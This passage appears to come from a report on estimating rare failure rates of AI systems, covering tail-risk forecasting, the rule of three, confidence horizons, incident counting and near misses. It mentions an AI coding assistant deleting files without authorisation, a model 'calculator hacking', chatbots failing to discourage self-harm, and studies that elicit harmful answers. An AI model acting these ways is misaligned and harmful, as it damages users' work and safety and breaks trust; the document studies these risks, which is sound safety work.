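The limit for the coding assistant was one unauthorised deletion per million sessions. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and a session usually contains many messages. If a simulation of 200,000 turns finds no cases, Williams and colleagues add half a case to the count, which gives a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000 turns. This avoids a forecast of zero, but the forecast is the same whether the failure happens once in a million turns or once in a billion.

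In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks by extrapolation. A model's replies to the same query vary, so each query has some probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that produces a harmful reply once in a thousand attempts will probably look safe in a single test. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include queries with higher probabilities than any in the test.

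Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that the analyst fits to the ten highest values in the test. In other words, the negative logarithm shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01. The negative logarithm has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Two more reductions by a third bring it to about 2.05, so the worst query in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about 13% of the time.

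Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, up to 900 times as many. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten.

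These experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries after release, which would not hold if attackers adapt to the model.

Estimating the probability that a model will answer a query harmfully normally takes thousands of samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to reduce that number. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a case. Across five small open models, they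 could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

Their results also show how unreliable a single test can be. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 attempts. Innocent rewording also changed the probabilities greatly. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. A prior based on one wording of each request could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

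Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model to produce them more often. Their estimates went as low as one in a billion, and for events rarer than one in ten million their method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for training. They needed events whose true probability they could calculate separately to check the estimates, so most of their 319 events were the appearance of a particular word in the output of two small models. It is not yet known whether the method works as well for harmful actions by large models. If an event can happen in several ways and the retrained copy produces only some of them, the estimate will be too low, and the usual diagnostics may not reveal the error.

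Other methods search for the inputs that cause failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that failures clustered on a few values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. By concentrating tests on such values and correcting for the uneven sampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs to estimate the failure rate with the same precision. Their rate assumes that every combination of names and numbers is equally common, which would not be true of real customers' questions.

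Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, borrowed a technique from structural reliability called subset simulation, which divides one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. Their limit state function is a length limit minus the length of the model's reply, so an overlong reply counts as a failure. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, they started with 1,000 random prompts, kept the 10% with the longest replies, generated similar prompts that also led to long replies, and again kept the top 10%. After three rounds, 23.3% of the replies passed the limit of 6,000 tokens (word fragments), so the estimated probability of an overlong reply was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. The estimate took 3,700 prompts.

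The random prompts came from a procedure based on a small language model, and replacing that model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

To use these tail estimates in a prior, the developer also has to estimate how common the relevant inputs are. If one session in 10,000 includes a request to clear out old files, and the coding assistant deletes the wrong ones in one of every 1,000 such sessions, these requests alone cause one failure in ten million sessions. Both figures are uncertain, so the prior has to be wide enough to reflect the uncertainty in each.

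### Failures nobody has thought to measure

All of these tail methods need a test for whether an output counts as a failure, so they can't provide a prior for a kind of failure nobody has defined. Deployment simulation does a little better because it includes an open-ended audit. Williams and colleagues found that this audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But that is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

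They also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times, and there are at most ten new kinds, this result rules out with 95% confidence any new kind that occurs in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 turns. A failure just below that threshold could still happen more than 28,000 times in a billion turns. A new tool or ability could also create failures that no old conversation would trigger.

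None of these methods supplies a rate for Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" scenarios, which still needs one. A developer could look at how often past releases brought surprises. In OpenAI's data, one of the three releases after GPT-5 is known to have introduced a new kind of misbehaviour. Three releases are too few to establish a rate, and a surprise as mild as calculator hacking is weak evidence of how serious the next one will be. This part of the prior is a judgement, which the developer should state separately from the forecasts.

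## How much does a period without incidents prove?

Developers hope that monitoring after release will record no severe failures. How strongly a clean record supports the model's safety depends on how much use it covers and on how much confidence the developer could already justify at release. We assume for now that monitoring catches every failure, so a period without incidents is also a period without failures.

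### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a model fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so long a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a failure rate is about 3/n after n sessions without a failure. If the coding assistant completes 3 million sessions without an unauthorised deletion, the bound is about one per million sessions. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the same bound would take 4.6 million sessions without one.

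"95% confidence" has two meanings here. In classical statistics, it means that if the rate were above the bound, a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time. In Bayesian statistics, it means that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) shows that the two approaches give the same result if the prior treats every failure rate as equally likely. With the Gamma(2, 1) prior used earlier for the coding assistant, the developer would need about 3.7 million clean sessions instead of 3 million.

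Even if the upper bound on the incident rate is low, an incident may still be likely over a long enough period. With the same flat prior, Littlewood and Wright's formula gives a probability of t/(t + s) that the next s uses will be clean after t clean uses. After 3 million clean sessions, the next 30,000 have a 99% chance of being clean, but the next 3 million have only a 50% chance.

### Driving to safety

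Demonstrating a very low failure rate with the rule of three takes an impractical amount of use. The best-known example is *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, American roads had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it. Showing that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a fatality.

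Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets of self-driving cars would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years of driving to show how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries, so test driving alone could not show this before the cars went on sale.

AI models accumulate exposure much faster than cars. A coding assistant with a million sessions a day would reach 3 million in three days. But establishing a limit of one failure per billion sessions would still take more than eight years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

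### Stating only the part of the prior that can be defended

The rule of three leaves out what the developer knew before release. A full prior includes that knowledge, but it also requires assumptions about things nobody knows. For example, an assessor who chooses a gamma distribution implicitly assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. When there are few or no incidents to correct those probabilities, the shape of the distribution can determine the result.

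Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this because the assessor only has to give a partial statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this target". Infinitely many priors are consistent with such a statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion given the data.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to the driving problem in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any road testing, that a car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. The least favourable prior puts that 90% exactly at the target rate, since a lower rate would make the clean record more likely. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because a barely unsafe car is the hardest to tell from a safe one.

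The prior odds that the car is safe enough are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence needs odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical figure. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure has prior odds of 1 to 9, which have to be multiplied by 171, and that takes 476 million miles.

So the conservative method can require either less or more driving than the rule of three, depending on the prior. It can never justify a rate below the target, however far the cars drive, because the assessor made no claim about such rates. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing list post by one of the researchers involved, repeats that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on earlier confidence.

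### The confidence horizon

Even 69 million miles is too many for a company deciding whether to let its first ten cars onto the road. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask the easier question of how much longer a system with a clean record so far can run before the chance of a failure becomes unacceptable. They call this amount of future use the confidence horizon.

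The assessor supplies one number, P, the prior probability that the system cannot fail in the stated way at all. If the system can fail, let x be its chance of getting through a period as long as the record so far. After one clean period, the probability of at least one failure in the next k periods of the same length is

(1 − P)(x − x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

The numerator is the probability that the system can fail, gets through the first period without failing, and then fails during the next k. The denominator is the probability that it gets through the first period without failing. The assessor does not know x, so they use the value between 0 and 1 that makes the result largest. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) had already proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that no other distribution of belief about a faulty system gives a larger result.

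For P = 0.9 and k = 5, the maximum is about 0.06, at x = 0.69. In this worst case, a faulty system has a 31% chance of failing in each period. The risk peaks there because a much less reliable faulty system would probably have failed already, and a much more reliable one would probably survive the next five periods. One clean period lowers the probability that the system is faulty from 10% to 7.1%, and a faulty system has an 84% chance of failing in the next five periods, so the overall chance of failure is about 6%. Without the clean period, the worst case would have been 10%.

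Only the ratio of future use to past use matters, so the result is the same whether a period contains a thousand sessions or a billion. Over one further period of equal length, the worst-case chance of failure is 2.6% for P = 0.9 and 17% for P = 0.5. As the ratio increases, that chance climbs back towards 1 − P. An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the model won't fail over a hundred times its past use must have started with P at about 0.95.

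Strigini and Povyakalo warn that it is too optimistic to assume a faulty system's failure probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The assumption looks cautious because it makes the average failure probability 50%. But a system that fails half the time would usually fail within the first few uses, so a few clean uses nearly rule out a fault. If P, the prior probability that the system has no faults, is 0.9, then after a thousand clean uses the flat assumption gives about a 0.009% chance of at least one failure in the next 5,000, compared with 6% in the worst case.

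### Growth shortens the horizon

The horizon is an amount of use, so a product reaches it sooner as it gains users. With constant use, k = 5 means that two months without incidents justify ten more. Suppose those two months were a pilot with 10,000 users and the developer then opened the product to a million. If each person used it as much as before, the ten months would shrink to about three days.

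Bishop and colleagues consider a car factory that adds vehicles to a fleet at a steady rate, so total use grows with the square of time. The horizon ends when total use reaches k + 1 times its present level, which happens when the elapsed time has grown by a factor of √(k + 1). The horizon is therefore (√(k + 1) − 1) times the time elapsed so far. For k = 5, a year without incidents justifies about another year and a half of operation, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

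Many software products grow faster than this. Bishop and colleagues do not work out exponential growth, but the same reasoning applies. If use doubles every D months, total use soon does too, and reaches k + 1 times its present level after D × log₂(k + 1) months. For k = 5, that is about 2.6D. If use doubles every three months, the horizon is a little under eight months. It is the same after two years without incidents as after one, because each new month brings so much more use than earlier months.

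| Future use as a multiple of past use (k) | P needed for 95% confidence | Horizon with constant use | Horizon with steady (linear) growth | Horizon if use doubles every D months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.5 × elapsed time | 0.22 × elapsed time | 0.6D |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1 × elapsed time | 0.41 × elapsed time | 1.0D |
| 5 | 0.92 | 5 × elapsed time | 1.45 × elapsed time | 2.6D |
| 10 | 0.93 | 10 × elapsed time | 2.32 × elapsed time | 3.5D |
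| 100 | 0.95 | 100 × elapsed time | 9.05 × elapsed time | 6.7D |

A developer can use the same calculation to control a rollout. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a company runs five vehicles for two years without an accident and then adds ten a month. The horizon drops from ten years to about ten months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about fifteen months. A sudden change in the pace of growth has a similar but temporary effect. In another example, a factory quadruples production after five years, and the horizon falls from 7.2 years to 4.5 before recovering within three years.

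### Could a language model be incapable of failing?

All of this depends on P being above zero. The idea that it can be comes from work on software for jobs such as shutting down a nuclear reactor. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, apply it only to programs simple enough to be "possibly perfect", and even then say nobody can be certain that they are perfect. Bishop and colleagues doubt that it applies to software that drives cars on public roads, since that software is complex and relies on machine learning.

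A high P is even harder to defend for a large language model. Its replies to the same request vary, so a harmful reply can be very unlikely without being impossible, as Angell and colleagues showed by sampling repeatedly. For the model by itself, a realistic P is close to zero for most kinds of failure.

A high P is easier to justify for a simple safeguard around the model. If ordinary code blocks every deletion until the user confirms it, engineers can test that code exhaustively or prove it correct, and a P of 0.9 might be reasonable. Bishop and colleagues make the same argument for vehicles in mines and factories, where a simple monitor can apply the brakes when an obstacle is too close. But P also has to account for the possibility that the designers misunderstood the hazard. A coding assistant that can write and run its own scripts might delete a file in a way the permission check does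 not cover.

Bishop and colleagues also describe a variant that does not require perfection. The assessor states a probability P that the failure rate is below some small bound q, and in the worst case a good system fails at exactly that rate. As long as q multiplied by the planned amount of use is tiny, the results are almost the same as before. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that a company's test cars will have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. If the company accepts a 10% chance of an accident during testing, k is 3. It could run one car for a month, three cars the next month and nine the month after. Those 13 car-months without an accident would justify another 39, or about four months with nine cars.

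The approximation breaks down as use grows. Suppose the developer of the coding assistant is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 100 million sessions, and again forecasts over a period five times as long as the clean record.

| Clean sessions so far | Sessions ahead | Worst-case chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 6.5% |
| 1 million | 5 million | 11% |
| 10 million | 50 million | 43% |

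With P = 0.9 for a system that cannot fail, all three figures would have been 6%. With the small bound, no clean record, however long, can give 94% confidence for more than about 6 million sessions ahead, because the calculation is still based on a good system failing once in 100 million sessions. Bishop and colleagues call such a prediction "neither useful nor credible" once the clean record is long enough. They propose gathering other evidence alongside the record, such as more simulation or verification, to justify a lower bound.

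For a language model, that evidence is limited. Suppose the lowest bound on the failure rate that a developer could defend were one in 200,000 messages, about the limit of OpenAI's deployment simulations. The developer could then be 94% confident of no failure over only about the next 12,000 messages, which a popular product handles in minutes. The confidence horizon is therefore most useful for small pilots, and for severe failures that a simple safeguard should make impossible. In mass use, a model with an acceptable failure rate will still fail sometimes, and the developer needs to estimate how often.

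### When uses are not independent

The rule of three and the confidence horizon both treat each use as an independent trial, but in practice uses resemble one another. Suppose a million clean sessions come from 2,000 customers, each of whom runs one automated task 500 times. If a task that works once always works, the developer has only 2,000 independent trials. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1.5 failing tasks per 1,000, whereas counting every session as a trial would give 3 failures per million.

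In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied what happens when the assessor merely suspects that failures cluster. Their model has two unknowns: the overall probability of failure, and the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. If the second is higher than the first, both failures and successes come in runs. In the extreme case, the system fails on every use or on none, so a thousand uses without failure are no better evidence than one.

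They gave their assessor a 5% prior probability that successive uses were positively correlated, and again took the worst case. As clean tests accumulated, confidence that the failure probability was below one in 10,000 at first rose almost as fast as with independent tests. It then peaked, and further clean tests reduced it towards zero.

Even a good system should fail eventually. In one example from Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a system with a target failure rate of one in 100,000 has been used 100,000 times without failure. If the system just meets the target and its failures are independent, the chance of such a record is only 37%. If it fails 10% of the time, but always in one unbroken run, the chance is 90%. A longer clean record would favor clustered failures over independent ones even more strongly. If uses are assumed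 to be independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate in this example is 4.7 in 100,000. Allowing a 0.35% prior probability that uses are positively correlated raises the bound to 1 in 10, about two thousand times higher.

These are worst cases, and few assessors would believe that a product with millions of varied users fails on every use or on none. The paper suggests treating the result as a prompt to look for possible explanations of the clean record other than safety, such as unusually easy inputs or output checks that miss failures. A developer can rule out some of these by counting the different customers and tasks in the record and checking whether a small group accounts for most of it.

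If the system might be incapable of failing, confidence no longer collapses, but it still stops short of certainty. With a 70% prior probability of a perfect system and a 5% probability of positive correlation, it levels off at about 93%. A few isolated failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than a perfect record would, because a system that fails and then immediately recovers cannot be one that always fails or never fails.

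### Starting again after a failure and a fix

After a failure, the developer will usually try to fix the cause. Littlewood and Wright showed that discarding the old record, treating the repaired system as new and waiting for a full period without failures can give too much confidence in the system, even though this approach seems cautious.

One example is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The requirement was 99% confidence that it would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,602 demands in a row without a failure, starting from a flat prior. Suppose the software fails on demand 1,000 and engineers fix the fault. They could restart the count and require another 4,602 demands without a failure. But restarting the count ignores the early failure, which is evidence that the software is of poor quality and may have other faults. A developer who can restart the test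 as often as necessary will also eventually pass by luck, even if the fixes achieve nothing.

Littlewood and Wright's alternative keeps all the data, including the failure, and assumes that the fix did not change the failure rate. With one failure, the software needs 6,635 demands in total. For safety-critical systems, they preferred a stricter requirement of 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed. This takes the same 4,602 demands if none fail, but 9,229 in total if one does.

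| Failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands if the test restarts | If the claim is about the failure rate | If the claim is about the next 46 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

For a claim about the failure rate, restarting the count after a failure is too lenient if the failure comes early and too strict if it comes late. For a claim about future use, restarting is always too lenient. The same holds for the coding assistant, with a flat prior and a limit of one deletion per million sessions. Its developer needs 3 million clean sessions for 95% confidence, or 4.74 million sessions in total if there is one failure. If that failure comes at session 500,000, the repaired assistant should complete about 4.2 million clean sessions, rather than the 3 million that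 restarting would require.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) repeated the reactor calculation but kept only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000. It then assumed the worst case within each range. The number of tests required for the next 46 demands rose from 4,602 to 46,861 if no test failed, and from 9,229 to 52,320 if one did. Most of the apparent strength of the original test therefore came from the shape of the prior.

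They also found that one failure can make the requirement impossible to meet. If the upper dividing line had been above about 2.2 in 10,000, no number of clean demands after a failure would have been enough. In the worst case, the true failure rate is at that line, where the chance of 46 successes in a row is below the required 99%. The assessor would need some other reason to believe the rate is lower. A failure affects the confidence horizon even more, because it proves that the system can fail and P drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this as realistic because the owner of a supposedly faultless product normally withdraws it after a failure and makes a new argument for the repaired version.

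Littlewood and Wright admitted that even their own rule is not fully conservative, because a fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. This is a greater concern for an AI model than for a reactor's shutdown software. Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to a machine-learning system may move its failure rate up and down without lasting improvement. If the developer of the coding assistant responds to a deletion by adding a confirmation step, it is fairly reasonable to assume that the failure rate is no worse than before, but the developer would need evidence to assume the same after retraining the model.

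## How should incidents and near misses be turned into a failure rate?

Once millions of people use a model, some failures are almost certain, and the developer has incidents to count. The expected count is a product of three factors:

recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × share of failures that someone records

The number of incidents can rise while the incident rate falls, if use of the system grows faster. For example, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares two years of crash reports to the US road safety regulator. Self-driving cars were involved in 537 incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But the distance they drove grew from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

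The mileage for 2025 is an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's published mileage by its share of the industry, using the average of two figures for that share, 49% and 68%. Using only one of them would give a rate of about 4.4 or 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so either figure supports the conclusion that the rate fell. A developer with complete usage logs doesn't have to estimate usage, but still has to consider which failures people report.

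### Why reports are a poor measure of failures

Public incident databases rely mainly on news stories. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a failure and an entry in such a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it, record it and disclose it. The report then has to reach the database and be accepted as relevant. If half of the failures that reached each filter passed it, the database would contain one failure in 64. If 60% passed, it would contain one in 21, so the count would triple without any change in the number of failures.

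The AI Incident Database, which depends on volunteers, had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news articles, had 9,218. The monitor often counts one event several times, because it may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate incidents. In the volunteer database, only 123 named contributors supplied 84% of submissions, so the count could drop if a few of them lost interest.

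Penalties also affect what people report. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American pilots and air traffic controllers. A pilot who reports a possible violation gets limited protection from punishment, and some pilots seem to file brief reports only for that reason. Tamuz concludes that changes in the number of voluntary reports do not reliably indicate changes in safety. Their content can be much more useful. Analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even when following at the prescribed distance. The warning did not reach the right officials, who acted only after several accidents.

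AI companies have a strong reason to keep few records. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a written account of harm can become evidence against the company in court. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies would share their incidents, but after eight years they mostly have not. Many instead collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. An assessor should therefore ask how a company collects its incidents before treating a low count as evidence of safety.

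Reviewing a random sample of sessions every month, using the same grading procedure, can reduce reporting bias because the result does not depend on whether users complain. However, this only works for fairly common failures. If the coding assistant deletes files without authorisation once in a million sessions, a sample of 10,000 sessions will almost always contain no such deletions.

### Comparing trends in harm and exposure

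Outsiders usually have neither usage logs nor a random sample, so Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate whether the failure rate rose or fell between two periods. The bias from unrecorded failures cancels out of this comparison if the same share goes unrecorded in both periods, but not if a lawsuit or a new reporting button changes that share.

Their method starts with a monitoring question, which specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count and over what period. For the coding assistant, the question could be "Each month, in how many paying customers' sessions where the assistant can change files does it delete files without authorisation?"

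The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, using incident databases only as a lower bound on harm. If neither is possible, experts suggest a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate.

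Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the two trends together determine the classification:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain or too close to flat, the result is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues reached this result for data breaches caused by AI-enabled attacks at large financial firms. Verizon's annual breach reports recorded 117 breaches at large financial organisations one year and 50 the next, while the financial sector's total rose from 927 to 1,300. The drop at large firms probably reflects a change in who contributed data. No source identified which breaches involved AI, and failed attacks usually go unreported.

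### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main case study concerns conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The aim is to find how many of these conversations include the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

The incident databases were of little help. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harms behind them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries about large groups of users or chatbots accounted for almost all of the increase. The OECD monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the team removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

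Mengesha and colleagues instead started from OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to their estimates of weekly American users across all chatbots, which were 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

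They used OpenAI's test results to estimate that the reply was harmful or inadequate about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. By this estimate, the number of conversations with such replies rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.7. The total number of conversations tripled, so the share with such replies fell by almost half, from 60% to 33%.

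The classification is "mitigating", with medium confidence. The team allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate. A simulation then gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

The evidence for the improvement comes mainly from OpenAI's test results, because the estimated number of users raises harm and exposure alike and largely cancels out of the ratio. OpenAI tested its own models on deliberately challenging conversations, so the results may not represent ordinary conversations or other companies' chatbots. If the assumptions are right, the 2025 average of 33% is also far too high for the chatbots people were using in December and too low for those they were using in January. Even so, the study shows why a public health official would need more than a falling rate, since by its estimates the number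 of harmful conversations grew by 1.6 million.

### One cause, many incidents

A developer who knows the exposure can put the incident count into the gamma update, but that update assumes the incidents are independent. When failures come in clusters, the estimated rate may still be right, but it is much less certain than it would be with the same number of independent failures.

Pan and colleagues measured this effect in their analysis of self-driving tests in California, which covered 479 disengagements by four companies. They assumed that each company's rate per mile changed by a constant percentage every month. With *t* for the month, the expected number of disengagements is

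miles driven × e^(α + βt)

A negative slope β means the cars are improving. To check the Poisson assumption, Pan and colleagues divided the variation of the monthly counts around the fitted line by the variation a Poisson model predicts. This ratio is the dispersion factor φ, and they multiplied the ordinary standard errors by √φ.

| Company | Disengagements | Dispersion factor φ | Slope β | Corrected standard error | Change in rate per month |
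|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

Waymo's slope would amount to a fall of about 40% over two years. Under the Poisson model its standard error is 0.011, so the slope is 1.9 standard errors below zero, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correction raises the standard error to 0.016, which puts the slope only 1.3 standard errors below zero. The apparent improvement can't then be distinguished from no change, and Pan and colleagues recommend continued monitoring rather than claiming progress. Cruise and Pony AI still show clear improvement after the correction. Pony AI does so despite having the fewest disengagements and the most clustering, because its decline is steep.

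The same correction affects safety claims. In the earlier example, 28 incidents in 39 million sessions left about a 4% chance that the coding assistant's failure rate exceeded one per million. If the dispersion factor is 3, a rough correction is to divide both the count and the new exposure by 3, as if the developer had seen about 9.3 incidents in 13 million sessions. With the same Gamma(2, 1) prior, the posterior becomes Gamma(11.3, 14), and the chance that the rate exceeds one per million rises to about 20%.

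This correction widens the estimate but doesn't explain the clusters. Pan and colleagues suggest that the clusters in California could have come from changes in the fleet or the routes. An AI developer can often explain clusters by reading the incidents and grouping them by cause. Twenty-eight incidents may need only a single repair if they share one cause, but they suggest a generally unreliable assistant if each has a different cause.

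### Why near misses may add nothing

Serious failures may be too rare to count, but there are often many near misses, which are events that could have become serious failures but did not. Suppose that in 10 million sessions the coding assistant tries 200 times to delete files without authorisation, and the permission check blocks every attempt.

The near-miss rate is 20 per million sessions. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an attempt gets past the check is 3/200, or 1.5%. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound on the rate of actual deletions:

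20 per million × 0.015 = 0.3 per million

The developer could already get this upper bound without the near misses. With no deletions in 10 million sessions, the rule of three gives 3/10,000,000, the same 0.3 per million. The result would be the same with 20 near misses or 20,000, because for N near misses in T sessions, (N/T) × (3/N) = 3/T.

Near misses tighten the estimate only if the developer has other evidence about how likely a near miss is to become serious. Suppose engineers run 3,000 unauthorised deletion commands against the permission check on a test machine, and the check blocks them all. The upper bound on that probability is then 0.1%, and the bound on deletions falls to about 0.02 per million sessions, a fifteenth of its previous value. This assumes that the test commands resemble those the assistant produces in real use.

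If the check had instead missed 30 of the 3,000 test commands, or 1%, the estimated rate of deletions would be about 0.2 per million. The check would have had only a 13% chance of blocking all 200 real attempts, so the clean record would look like luck.

An escalation rate borrowed from healthcare would not be a sound basis for an estimate about AI, because two figures from that industry can differ by a factor of more than 60. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm, which is between four and five near misses for every harmful event. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

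### How nuclear regulators estimate escalation

Nuclear regulators use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that an incident would escalate. In the *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review the reports that plants must file about unusual events. If a plant lost its outside power supply, for instance, they calculate the probability that this would have damaged the reactor core. If a safety system was broken but nothing else happened, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while the system was out of service.

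As a simplified example, suppose a plant has lost outside power and needs at least one of two emergency generators. Each fails 2% of the time, and if both fail, the crew has a 5% chance of failing to restore power before the core overheats. If these failures are independent, the probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 20 in a million. Engineers can estimate each number from tests and experience with similar equipment, even if no core has ever been damaged this way.

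The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if its estimated probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and an important precursor if it is at least one in 10,000. NRC staff screened 165 reports from 2024, analysed 24 in more detail and found nine precursors (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). They identified a tenth through an inspection. In one of these events, a reactor in Texas lost outside power and shut down, and its emergency generators started as intended. The estimated probability of core damage was four in a million.

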